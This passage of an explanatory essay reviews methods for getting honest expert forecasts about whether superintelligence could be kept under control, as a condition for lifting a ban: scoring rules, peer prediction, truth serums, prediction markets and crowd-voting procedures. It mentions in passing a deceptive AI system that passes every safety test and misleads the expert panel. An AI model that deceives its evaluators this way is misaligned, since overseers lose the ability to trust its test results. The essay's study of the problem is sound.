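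The choice shows the direction of the misreport but not its size. The expert must also have no separate interest in the action, so the action could not be funding inspectors from her own institute.

More seriously, the test can miss misreports meant to influence the decision, which matter most here. An engineer who exaggerates to get the ban lifted may value a dollar equally whether or not control holds. She would then be indifferent between the two tosses, and the test would classify her report as honest. Tsakas's proof doesn't cover her case because it assumes that she chose her report only for the prize.

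The test also needs an observable outcome besides the coin toss, because its first step awards the prize according to whether control held. If experts expect never to learn whether it did, the scoring rule gives them no reason to choose one report over another, and their choice between the tosses has no bearing on what they reported.

Tsakas (2023), *Belief identification by proxy*, presents a later method that identifies the belief itself. His example is a woman whose paralysed husband has a 50% chance of receiving a new drug instead of a placebo in a trial. She would value money more if he recovered, so a bet on his recovery would not reveal her belief. The researcher instead asks her for the probability that he received the drug if he recovers, and the probability that he received it if he doesn't. Once his health is known, she has no reason to care which he took, so ordinary scoring rules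 work for both answers. The researcher can then combine her answers with the known 50% chance to calculate how likely she thinks he is to recover without the drug.

For superintelligence, the government could secretly toss a coin to decide whether to fund the inspectors. It could then ask experts how likely it is that the inspectors were funded if control holds, and how likely if control fails. It could pay for the second answer only after control had failed. An expert who knew how the government would combine her answers into a belief could also choose answers that would lead to the decision she wanted.

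## Scoring experts against one another

A government cannot score forecasts about superintelligence until it learns whether humans kept control, but it has all the experts' reports as soon as the survey closes. *Peer prediction* is a family of methods for paying respondents based on how their reports compare with one another rather than with an outcome. The government could use such a method while the ban was in force and pay everyone within a week. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 of these methods.

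### From matching answers to predicting them

The simplest method rewards people for giving the same answer. In a 2004 computer game by Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish, two players saw the same image and scored if their labels for it matched. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type only "lynx", because her partner probably can't tell one species of lynx from another. An AI researcher who had seen an unpublished test in which a method of control failed would have the same reason to ignore it, since her colleagues' answers could not reflect it.

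Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a better method in 2005. It pays a respondent for how well her answer predicts a colleague's, even if the two answers differ.

Suppose each expert has examined one piece of evidence about a method of control. If the method works, 60% of the experts have seen encouraging evidence, and if it doesn't, 20% have. Everyone starts out thinking that the two cases are equally likely. An expert with encouraging evidence now puts the chance that the method works at 75%, so she expects a randomly chosen colleague to have encouraging evidence with a probability of

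0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%.

For an expert with discouraging evidence, the same calculation gives 33%.

The experts report only which kind of evidence they saw. The government converts each report into the matching forecast, 50% or 33%, and scores it by Brier's rule against a colleague's report. If the colleague is honest, an expert with encouraging evidence scores an average of 0.75 by reporting it and 0.72 by lying. An expert with discouraging evidence averages 0.78 by reporting it and 0.75 by lying. Nobody gains by being the only one to lie, so honesty is an equilibrium.

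To do the conversion, the government has to know what the experts believed at the start and how each kind of evidence changes their beliefs, and it knows neither of these for superintelligence.

### Prelec's Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, gets this information from the respondents. It asks each of them for an answer, and for a prediction of how many others will give each possible answer. A respondent who gives answer *k* receives an information score of

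ln(*x*ₖ / *y*ₖ),

where *x*ₖ is the share of respondents who gave that answer and *y*ₖ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it. She also receives a prediction score, the sum over all answers *j* of

*x*ⱼ × ln(*p*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ),

where *p*ⱼ is the share she predicted for answer *j*. This is zero if her predictions were exactly right and negative otherwise.

Suppose the government asks experts whether the probability of control is at least 90%. They all predict that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. Those who say yes score ln(0.30 / 0.20) ≈ 0.41, and those who say no score ln(0.70 / 0.80) ≈ −0.13. Everyone also loses about 0.03 for the inaccurate prediction, so the totals are 0.38 and −0.16. The minority scores higher because its answer was more common than people expected. Prelec later used the same idea in a voting procedure that picks the "surprisingly popular" answer.

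The method relies on people treating their own view as evidence about other people's views. In the example with two kinds of evidence, experts who saw encouraging evidence expect 50% of their colleagues to have seen it too, while the rest expect 33%. Each expert therefore thinks the group underestimates how common her own answer is. If everyone else answers honestly, an expert with encouraging evidence can expect an information score of 0.11 for an honest answer and −0.19 for a false one.

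This argument assumes that all respondents started from the same beliefs and would interpret the same evidence in the same way. Lehmann notes that in real datasets respondents' starting beliefs often differ widely. AI researchers whose estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from 0% to almost 100% probably differ in more than the evidence they have seen. The original method also needs a large group and a fixed list of answers, so the government could ask for a yes or no, or for one of several ranges, but not an exact probability.

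### Forecasting another group's median

*Reciprocal scoring*, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, does let experts report exact probabilities. The government would divide its panel at random into two groups. Once everyone had reported, it would pay the members of each group according to how close their group's median was to the other group's median. A group's median is usually more accurate than a typical member's answer, so it can serve as a rough substitute for the truth.

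Karger and colleagues tested a version of this with ten forecasting tasks on 1,284 people recruited online. One group received no payment for accuracy, and another was paid according to the true outcomes. The researchers told a third group that they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusual accuracy. Lehmann reports that the third group was significantly more accurate than the unpaid group and about as accurate as the group paid according to true outcomes.

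Those participants had good reason to think that superforecasters would be close to the truth. They would have had less reason to expect this of a second group much like their own, and nobody has a record of accurate forecasts about superintelligence. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The two teams' medians were fairly similar, but nobody could observe the true effects, so the agreement may have come from shared mistakes.

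The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 applied the idea to human extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% and experts put it at 6%. In both groups, people who predicted the others' answers more accurately tended to give lower estimates of the risk.

The result may show only that people with unusual views underestimate how unusual they are, not that the lower estimates were better. A participant who put the risk at 50% and assumed that many others were equally alarmed would have predicted their answers badly even if 50% was right. Still, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) include comparisons with peers among the ways to identify skilled forecasters when questions take years to resolve.

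Reciprocal scoring would also give an honest expert a reason to report something other than her belief. Suppose she believes the probability of control is 95%, but expects many members of the other group to understate it to protect the ban, lowering that group's median to 70%. Her group earns the most if its median is also 70%, so if she cares only about the payment, she should report 70%.

### When 23% of a panel is not a 23% chance

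The Forecasting Research Institute faced a related problem in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its November report on the first three rounds of a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels and do years of research in days or weeks. Respondents estimated what percentage of the panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

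The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first presented as the probability of the rapid scenario. After readers objected that the experts had predicted a share of votes and not a probability, the institute corrected the wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose that scenario.

The two can be far apart. Suppose an expert sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 75% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and 10% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. Her best prediction of the share is

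0.20 × 75% + 0.80 × 10% = 23%.

A colleague who sees only a 5% chance, but expects shares of 80% and 20%, also predicts a share of 23%. The predicted share is guaranteed to equal the probability only if the panel is sure to be unanimous and right.

The best answer also depends on the scoring. The survey penalised the square of the error, which makes the average of the possible shares the best prediction. If it had penalised the size of the error instead, the first expert should have answered 10%, the share she thinks most likely. Few respondents probably worked this out, and at least one later said he had misread the question.

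The institute's researchers had a reasonable motive for asking about votes. In 2030 people may still disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone will be able to count the panellists' choices and score the predictions. The researchers also trusted the panel's collective judgement more than any one member's. The mistake affected only one of 18 questions.

A government could recover the probability by also asking each expert what share would choose the rapid scenario if it happened, and what share would if it didn't. The first expert would answer 75% and 10%, so her probability is (23 − 10) / (75 − 10) = 20%. But only one of the two extra answers could be checked, and an expert with a stake in the ban could misreport the other to get the probability she wanted.

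### Markets that use the last forecast as the answer

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which experts forecast one after another, each seeing all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed probability of ending. The last forecast then stands in for the true outcome, because the last expert has seen the most information.

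The market pays an expert for improving on the forecast before hers. If she changes it from *q*₀ to *q* and the last forecast is *r*, she receives

*r* × ln(*q* / *q*₀) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*₀)).

Suppose she raises the forecast from 60% to 80%. If the last forecast is 90%, she earns 0.19, and if it is 50%, she loses 0.20.

An expert near the end could raise her own pay by misleading the people after her, so the last few receive a flat fee. Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for how many later forecasts it takes to make such a lie unprofitable, and prove that honesty is then an equilibrium. Six are enough if each expert has one piece of evidence that points the right way two thirds of the time. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves on anyone else's forecast, so they all earn nothing.

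The proof assumes that the experts started from the same beliefs and that their errors are independent. But AI researchers read the same papers and test the same models. One encouraging result of the kind just described would justify raising a probability from 50% to 67%. If ten experts in a row rely on the same result, and each treats the others' forecasts as separate evidence, the forecast rises to 99.9%. Scoring them against the final forecast then rewards all of them for raising it.

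A single expert could also mislead the market to keep the ban. Suppose the forecast is 90% and her evidence is encouraging, so an honest report would raise the forecast to about 95%. If she pretends her evidence is discouraging, the forecast falls to 82%, and later experts who believe her start from there. If one unit of the score is worth $1,000 and later evidence eventually outweighs her lie, the lie costs her about $74 on average. Srinivasan and colleagues left experimental tests of their market to future work.

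### Tests of the truth serum and of peer betting

In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used the truth serum to ask psychologists about questionable research practices. More than 2,000 took part. The researchers promised a donation to charity for each response, and told one group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others, and 35% admitted to presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted, compared with 27%. Few people would falsely confess to such things, so the higher figures are probably closer to the truth.

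The survey did not really test the formula, however. *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) points out that the researchers never explained the scoring to the psychologists, telling them only that it came from a paper in *Science* and rewarded telling the truth. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it generally works, with or without a sound formula behind it.

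In one experiment by Ray Weaver and Prelec, people making a hypothetical choice said they would donate 77% of their earnings, while people making a real choice gave 44%. People who received the message about truth-telling before making a hypothetical choice said they would donate 47%. The message helped less in an experiment by Lint Barrage and Min Sok Lee, where 81% of students voted for a hypothetical donation without the message, 66% did so with it, and 40% voted for a real donation. In that experiment, the message affected only women and people without experience of such studies.

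AI researchers would probably look up the scoring formula, and some of them work on similar methods. They would find that honesty is the best strategy only if the other experts are honest too, which the government can't promise. A survey on superintelligence would therefore need a method that still works after the government has explained it.

Baillon and colleagues designed *peer betting* to be simple enough to explain. The government would announce the share of yes answers it expects. Anyone who said yes would then earn the actual share minus the expected share, and anyone who said no would earn the reverse. In their first experiment, participants could do a tedious task to obtain a clue before answering. Compared with a flat fee, paying for correct answers raised the share who did the task by about 23 percentage points, and peer betting raised it by nearly two thirds as much. In a second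 experiment, peer betting led more people to admit to breaching health guidance during the pandemic.

The evidence is still limited. Lehmann mentions a study of a very similar bet that found no effect on honesty, and concludes that organisations should not yet rely on any of these methods.

### Why experts can earn more by lying together

Honest reporting is usually only one of several equilibria in peer prediction. In a 2014 experiment by Xi Alice Gao and colleagues, online participants played a simple peer-prediction game many times and were shown what each combination of answers would pay. They soon coordinated on false answers that paid more than the truth, while a control group on a fixed wage reported more honestly. This was a harsh test, because a survey on superintelligence would not give experts dozens of rounds to learn which answers pay most. But experts can talk to one another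 and calculate the payoffs beforehand.

In the earlier example of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's method, honest experts earn 0.75 or 0.78 on average, depending on their evidence. If they all say their evidence was discouraging, each earns 0.89 for certain. The government then pays the most for uninformative answers, and would probably keep the ban because of them.

Experts can gain by misreporting together even if only some of them take part. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) studies such groups, using an example with 40 of 100 respondents. On the panel of 101, a group of 18 is enough. If all 18 report discouraging evidence and everyone else is honest, each member can expect to earn more than by being honest, whatever her own evidence. Eighteen campaigners for the ban could therefore promote it and expect a higher payment for doing so.

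Researchers have tried to make honesty the equilibrium with the highest reward. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) achieves this in general with a small change to the original method. Other solutions require many questions. In one family of methods that Lehmann describes, a question with ten possible answers would need a survey of more than 20 questions.

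*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) explains why such solutions can still fail. These solutions assume that respondents' answers can be correlated only through the information the survey is meant to collect. If respondents also share other information, no method in a broad class can ensure in every setting that honesty is the best equilibrium for everyone. AI researchers share a great deal of other information, and could all base their answers on the mood at the latest conference or a famous colleague's latest remarks. The paper recommends checking some answers against the truth instead, which is impossible here.

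Experts can honestly agree and still be wrong. Suppose every expert trusts a safety test that a deceptive system would pass. They would all sincerely report a high probability of control and predict one another's answers well, so every method in this family would give them high scores. An expert who doubted the test would usually score lower, unless enough colleagues shared her doubts.

### Adding a stake in the ban

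Lehmann's review assumes that respondents don't care what happens to the information they provide, and notes that those who do care need different methods. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that most guarantees also require the respondent's benefit to rise in proportion to her score. If the government instead gave a prize to the top third of scorers, honesty might no longer be an equilibrium. The paper designs methods that work for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, but they may not work for an expert who also cares about the ban.

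Wüthrich and colleagues wrote that they knew of no peer-prediction model that handled such outside stakes. An older model in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock, 2016) comes close. It describes betting markets in which arbiters vote on what happened. The arbiters may have bet themselves, so they can profit from a false vote.

The method compares each arbiter's vote with that of a randomly chosen colleague and pays only if they match. Let *m*₁ be the probability of a colleague's yes according to an arbiter who honestly thinks the answer is yes, and *m*₀ the same probability according to one who thinks it is no. Let *c* be the midpoint between the two. Two matching yes votes earn each arbiter *k* × (1 − *c*) and two matching no votes earn *k* × *c*, where *k* sets the size of the payments. If the others are honest, an honest vote earns more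 than a false one by

*k* × (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / 2.

Suppose the chance of lifting the ban equals the share of 100 experts who say control is at least 90% likely. An expert with $1 million at stake then has an expected gain of $10,000 from switching her answer. If experts who believe the answer is yes expect 70% of their colleagues to say yes, and those who believe it is no expect 50%, *k* must be at least $100,000 to offset that gain. Two experts who both say yes then earn $40,000 each, and two who both say no earn $60,000 each. Paying the whole panel costs about $3 million on average.

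Under the scoring rules discussed earlier, no finite budget could remove every exaggeration, because an expert could always exaggerate her number slightly. Here she can only answer yes or no, so a finite payment can be enough. But the model assumes that her belief is also a yes or no. An expert who believes 89.9% and one who believes 90% would expect almost the same answers from their colleagues, so the difference between *m*₁ and *m*₀ would be close to zero. The required payment grows without limit as that difference shrinks.

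Freeman and colleagues also need clear questions for this reason. Everyone who looks up the winner of a basketball final will expect others to report the same team, but people may honestly disagree about whether a politician lied in a debate. A question about controlling superintelligence is much more like the one about the politician.

Their guarantee also requires the outcome to change gradually with the votes. They make a bet's payoff follow the share of yes votes, because with a sharp threshold one arbiter could decide the whole outcome. The guarantee also requires a limit on each arbiter's stake. They get this by assuming a limited betting budget, but nothing similar limits how much an expert cares about human survival.

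No peer-prediction model from 2024 to 2026 appears to include experts who want to influence the decision. The closest is the model of Baillon and colleagues, which covers expressive responding because people in it may dislike giving a particular answer. Suppose the government expects 40% of experts to say yes, and an expert who believes yes expects 50%. With a bet scaled to $250, she expects to gain $25 by saying yes and to lose $25 by saying no. The $50 difference is just enough to offset $50 worth of discomfort at seeming to endorse the AI companies. But the model leaves out an expert who says no to keep the ban, because it assumes a crowd so large that one answer has no effect on the total.

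## Survey designs that work without payments

A payment for honesty has to outweigh whatever an expert stands to gain or lose from the decision. Another approach is to design the survey so that honest answers usually bring experts the decision they want, which gives them a reason to be honest without payment. Schoenebeck and Tao (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, designed such a procedure for groups that must choose between two options without being sure of the facts. It builds on an earlier method for finding the right answer when most people are wrong.

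### Choosing the answer that is more popular than expected

Most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) recover the right answer from the same crowd by also asking each person to predict how others will answer. They then choose the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that more people give than the crowd predicted. People who say "yes" expect almost everyone to agree, while people who know about Harrisburg expect to be in the minority. The crowd therefore predicts more "yes" answers than it gives, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

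Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% would say yes if it were not. People know both rates but not which one applies, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. If 60% say yes, that is fewer than they predicted, which suggests the correct answer is no.

On 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. Majorities go wrong because a vote counts shared knowledge once for every voter. For example, everyone knows that expensive artworks are rare. When shown a $100,000 work, an average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising it as expensive, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time.

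The advantage is smaller for forecasts. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tested the method on sports and elections. Among people who did well on a knowledge test, it picked the winner in 60.2% of American football games and 82.7% of election races, compared with 59.0% and 79.6% for a majority vote. Among people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, it did worse than a majority vote (71.8% against 77.3%). A government could test experts' knowledge of AI, but nobody has a test of how well they judge whether superintelligence can be controlled. Lehmann describes a related method, by Asa Palley and Jack Soll, whose advantage also shrank as the tasks came closer to real forecasting.

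These respondents had no stake in which answer won. Prelec and colleagues warn that on a controversial question, someone could help an option win by predicting less support for it than they expect. They suggest discouraging this with payments based on the Bayesian truth serum. Schoenebeck and Tao discourage it by the way they count predictions.

### The procedure step by step

Applied to the ban, their procedure has five steps.

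1. Each expert chooses one of four statements: she wants the ban lifted whatever the evidence, she wants it kept whatever the evidence, her evidence has made her more inclined to lift it than before, or her evidence has made her less inclined.
2. Experts who chose one of the last two statements, here called *swing experts*, predict what percentage of the panel will support lifting the ban.
3. The government counts as support everyone who always wants the ban lifted and every swing expert who has become more inclined to lift it.
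4. The government enters a prediction of 0% for each expert who always wants the ban lifted and 100% for each one who always wants it kept. It then finds the median of all the predictions.
5. If more than half the panel always want the ban lifted, or always want it kept, they get their wish. Otherwise the government lifts the ban only if support exceeds the median prediction.

The swing experts report which way their evidence moved them, which may differ from what they would do today. An expert whose probability of control rose from 10% to 30% counts as support, even if she would still keep the ban.

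Suppose 30% of the experts always want the ban lifted, 30% always want it kept, and 40% are swing experts who want it lifted only if superintelligence is safe. Everyone initially thinks superintelligence is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If it is safe, 90% of the swing experts see encouraging evidence, and if it is unsafe, 60% do.

A swing expert with encouraging evidence now thinks superintelligence is safe with a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. She expects encouraging evidence to have reached

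0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%

of the swing experts, so she predicts total support of 30% + 0.4 × 78% = 61.2%. A swing expert with discouraging evidence puts the probability of safety at 20%, and the same calculation gives a prediction of 56.4%. The zeros and hundreds from the other experts cancel out, so the median is one of these two numbers.

| | Superintelligence is safe | Superintelligence is unsafe |
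|---|---|---|
| Always want the ban lifted | 30% | 30% |
| Swing experts with encouraging evidence | 36% | 24% |
| Total support for lifting | 66% | 54% |
| Median prediction | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| Decision by plain majority | Lift | Lift |
| Decision by Schoenebeck and Tao's procedure | Lift | Keep |

If the swing experts voted according to their evidence, a majority would lift the ban in both cases. The procedure lifts it only in the safe case, because the 54% support in the other case is lower than anyone predicted.

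Chance can still produce the wrong decision. On a panel of 100 with these proportions, the procedure would lift the ban about 0.6% of the time if superintelligence were unsafe, and keep the ban about 1.5% of the time if superintelligence were safe. A plain majority rule would lift the ban about 87% of the time in the unsafe case. But these figures assume that experts' errors are independent. If one misleading result encouraged 90% of the swing experts at once, support would be 66% and the government would lift the ban, no matter how large the panel was.

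### Why neither individuals nor groups gain by lying

Honest answers are an equilibrium. Schoenebeck and Tao prove the stronger result that, on a large panel, no group of experts of any size can do noticeably better by lying together.

Swing experts have nothing to gain from answering dishonestly, because honest answers almost always lead to the decision they want. Experts who always want the ban lifted want support to be as high as possible and the median prediction as low as possible. The government already counts each of them as a supporter and enters 0% as their prediction, so they could do no better by posing as swing experts. The same holds in reverse for experts who always want the ban kept. The two committed groups have no reason to work together, because any noticeable gain for one is a loss for the other.

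Using the median prevents entries of 0% and 100% from outweighing the swing experts' predictions, as long as neither committed group is a majority. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) finds that the median performs better overall than the mean, although it does not solve every problem.

The procedure also lets experts express a policy view truthfully. An expert who believes control is 95% likely but would never accept a 5% chance of failure can choose the second statement instead of understating her belief.

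### What the experts would have to know

The swing experts' predictions depend on how many colleagues they think always want the ban lifted. If they think the share is 20% when it is really 30%, their predictions fall by ten points, to 51.2% and 46.4%. If superintelligence is unsafe, support is still 54%, which now exceeds the median prediction, so the government lifts the ban.

Schoenebeck and Tao therefore assume that everyone knows the share of each type. This is plausible in their main example, a university department hiring a colleague, where the theorists predictably want another theorist. It is much less plausible for AI researchers. A preliminary survey could estimate the shares, but committed experts would have a reason to pose as swing experts.

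They also prove that no procedure that ignores experts' names can work reliably without this knowledge. In their counterexample, adapted to the ban, one expert in six sees encouraging evidence if superintelligence is safe, and none do if it is unsafe. The panel may consist entirely of swing experts, or a third of it may always want the ban lifted. If superintelligence is unsafe, that third can pose as swing experts, and half of them can claim to have seen encouraging evidence. One answer in six is then encouraging, just as on an honest panel of swing experts when superintelligence is safe, so the government cannot reliably tell the two situations apart.

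The experts must also agree on how common encouraging evidence would be in each case, here 90% and 60%, and reason correctly from those rates, which people rarely do. In the experiment in *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024), very few predictions matched the correct calculation, and about 57% did not even fall between the correct answer and the one that ignores the starting probabilities. Schoenebeck and Tao reply that rough predictions are good enough. In the example, the procedure works as long as the median prediction is between 54% and 66%. The bigger problem is that nobody knows the true rates for superintelligence, so the experts could all be wrong about them.

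### A majority's wish is not a certificate of safety

Even when every assumption holds, the procedure finds only what a majority of the panel would want if they knew the facts. If 51% of the panel always want the ban lifted, perhaps because they own shares in AI companies, the government lifts it regardless of the evidence. A dangerous system that behaved well in every test could also mislead a panel of swing experts. Prelec and colleagues suggest making this limit explicit by asking what is more likely "given current evidence".

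The government could require more than a simple majority. Schoenebeck and Tao give a two-thirds version, in which the government compares support with the prediction two thirds of the way up the list instead of the median. The ban then stays if more than a third of the panel always want it kept. With a 90% requirement, which is closer to the Statement's "broad scientific consensus", just over a tenth of the panel could keep the ban whatever the evidence. In the example, the 30% who always want the ban would keep it in place even if superintelligence were safe.

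Safety is also a matter of degree. For questions with more than two possible answers, Schoenebeck and Tao ask each swing expert for a threshold instead of a prediction. The threshold is how much support she would need to see before she wanted the ban lifted. This lets an expert who tolerates a 5% risk and one who tolerates 1% both take part. But each must know how common encouraging evidence would be at every level of risk, which is even harder than knowing two rates.

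### Later work on the same problem

Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues show in *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (2023) that a plain majority vote can suffice if the voters are sophisticated enough. On a large panel, if no group of voters would want to change its votes, the outcome is the one an informed majority would choose. In the example, swing experts with encouraging evidence would have to vote for lifting only about 70% of the time, and the other swing experts would never have to vote for it. Support would then be 55% if superintelligence were safe and 47% if it were not. A panel seems unlikely to work this out and stick to it.

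A simpler solution is to hold a poll, publish the result and then hold the vote that counts. Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2025) propose this in *The Art of Two-Round Voting*, partly because they think people may not trust a procedure as complicated as the one from 2021. In the example with 100 experts, if the poll shows at least 61% support for lifting the ban, swing experts should conclude that superintelligence is probably safe. They then all vote to lift the ban, and the measure passes with 70%. If poll support is lower, they all vote to keep the ban, and only 30% of the experts vote to lift it.

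The experts still need to know the share of each type and the rates of encouraging evidence. The only test so far used AI agents as voters, 40 at a time, in simulated hiring decisions. When the evidence was misleading in a way similar to the example, agents using the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 chose correctly in 56% of single votes and 88% of two-round votes. Agents using GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, were right about half the time in both kinds of vote. Nobody appears to have tried either procedure on human experts. Schoenebeck and Tao suggested starting with groups choosing a film.

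*Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) removes the need to know how evidence is distributed. In its simplest version, a randomly drawn committee bets on the margin of its own vote before voting. Large rewards for accurate bets give members a reason to study the question until their remaining errors are unrelated and cancel out. But this brings back payments, with no limit on the budget. It also assumes that members can learn with finite effort what each option is worth to them, and experts currently cannot learn whether superintelligence would stay under control, however much they study.

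Deng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences*, consider landlords and tenants voting on a tax that may raise or lower rents. Given the same facts, the two groups want opposite things. If the groups are close in size, then under mild assumptions no procedure can reliably find the choice the majority would make if informed. Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations*, are more optimistic about cases in which only limited numbers of voters can coordinate. The ban probably avoids the kind of conflict that landlords and tenants face, since hardly anyone would want it lifted only if superintelligence were dangerous.

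### Asking about beliefs and policy separately

A government that doubts these assumptions could still improve an ordinary survey. The easiest change is to ask separately how likely control is and whether to lift the ban. On the panel of 101, the ten experts who think control is 95% likely but find a 5% risk unacceptable could then report 95% and vote to keep the ban.

This works only if the decision depends on the vote rather than the probabilities, since the ten would otherwise understate their beliefs as before. Researchers would then be deciding how much risk everyone else must bear, which is a serious drawback even if the data improve. The probabilities could still sway politicians and the public, so some experts would have a reason to slant them.

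The order and wording of the questions may also help. The survey could ask for the probability before mentioning the ban. Similarly, Prior and colleagues got less partisan answers when they left the president out of their questions. But experts would probably still know what the survey was for.

### Anonymous answers or named ones

Anonymity would protect an engineer who thinks her employer's work is dangerous, and it would make bribes harder to enforce. Without it, experts might report what their colleagues want to hear. But anonymity would also protect campaigners who exaggerate, and skating judges stayed biased after their scores became anonymous.

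As a compromise, an independent office could record the experts' names and publish only their answers. It would have to round the answers, because otherwise an expert could promise a company that she would report 97.3% and later point to that number in the published list as proof. Rounding to the nearest five percentage points would prevent this, but it would also turn both 88% and 92% into 90%, which matters if 90% is the threshold.

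### A small panel drawn at random

Drawing the panel at random from a list of qualified researchers would stop companies and campaign groups from nominating people whose answers they could predict. It would also keep campaigners from knowing in advance whom to persuade. Someone would still have to compile the list, and people who declined to serve could skew the result.

A smaller panel discourages expressive answers but encourages strategic ones. On a panel of 101, the engineer with $100,000 at stake gave up only $1.30 on average by showing her anger at the AI companies. On a panel of 11, with the same 70% chance that each colleague reports 90% or more, her chance of being pivotal is about 10%, so the same answer would cost her about $10,300, which gives her a good reason to report what she believes. But a colleague who believes 85% and wants the ban lifted has far more reason to exaggerate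 on the small panel, because his answer is far more likely to matter.

Earlier models of advice suggested that small groups are more honest, because a lie might move the policy further than the liar wants. This applies only when the policy has many possible settings. A ban is either in place or lifted, so an expert who wants it lifted cannot overshoot.

Small panels also make more mistakes by chance. If the government drew 11 members at random from the honest panel of 101, where 60 believe 95% and 41 believe 85%, the median would be 85% about one time in four. The ban would then stay, even though the full panel's median is high enough for it to be lifted.

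### Excluding people with a stake, or disclosing it

Excluding people who work for AI companies or own their shares would remove some financial motives, but it could also reduce the panel's expertise, as it did on the US drug committees.

The choice of whom to exclude could even decide the outcome. If twenty of the sixty experts who believe 95% work for AI companies, excluding them lowers the honest median from 95% to 85% and the honest mean from 90.9% to 89.9%. The ban then stays under either rule, even though nobody has lied. The twenty may be too optimistic about their employers' work, or they may know something the others don't.

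If experts disclose their stakes instead, the government can keep everyone on the panel and calculate the result with and without each group. A conclusion that holds in every version deserves more confidence than one that depends on including company staff. However, disclosure does not remove the motives those stakes create.

### Hiding the rule, or using the survey only as advice

If experts don't know the threshold, they can't calculate exactly how many false answers would keep the ban. But they still know which way to exaggerate, so secrecy weakens the incentive to misreport without removing it, as Boutilier noted.

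Keeping the threshold secret would also make people suspect that the government had chosen it after seeing the answers. The government could prove otherwise by depositing a sealed copy with a court before the survey and opening it after the survey closed. But a legislature would still have to pass a law whose central condition was secret, and the secrecy would work only once.

Treating the survey as advice avoids a fixed threshold, so two experts could no longer block a finding of consensus by reporting 0%. The government could examine those two answers and discount them if the experts gave no good argument for them. But an advisory survey can still have consequences, as the vote on baseball tickets suggested, so experts would still have a reason to slant their answers. The government would also be free to emphasise whichever answers suited it, so a condition meant to bind politicians to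 scientific consensus would be left to their discretion.

### Requiring reasons and checkable evidence

The survey could ask each expert to explain her number and supply evidence others can check, such as test results or a proof. An expert who reports 0% to protect the ban would then need an argument colleagues could examine. Writing down reasons on both sides might also help people who have no settled estimate and would otherwise base one on their loyalties.

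Experts can give reasons that are true but selective. Suppose a method of control passed 15 of 20 tests. An expert who wants the ban lifted can truthfully describe only the 15 passes, and one who wants it kept can describe only the five failures. The government could guard against this by requiring laboratories to register safety tests before running them and to report all the results. If it knows that a company ran a test, it can treat a missing result as a bad sign. Companies would object that some results reveal trade secrets or dangerous methods, so independent reviewers might have to examine those in private.

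The requirement would also favour experts who write well or have staff to help them, and penalise those whose judgement rests on long experience they find hard to put into words. Whoever decides which explanations are good enough could tilt the panel by rejecting one side's reasons more often. If the reviewers can judge the evidence well enough to screen explanations fairly, the government may learn more from their assessment than from the experts' numbers.
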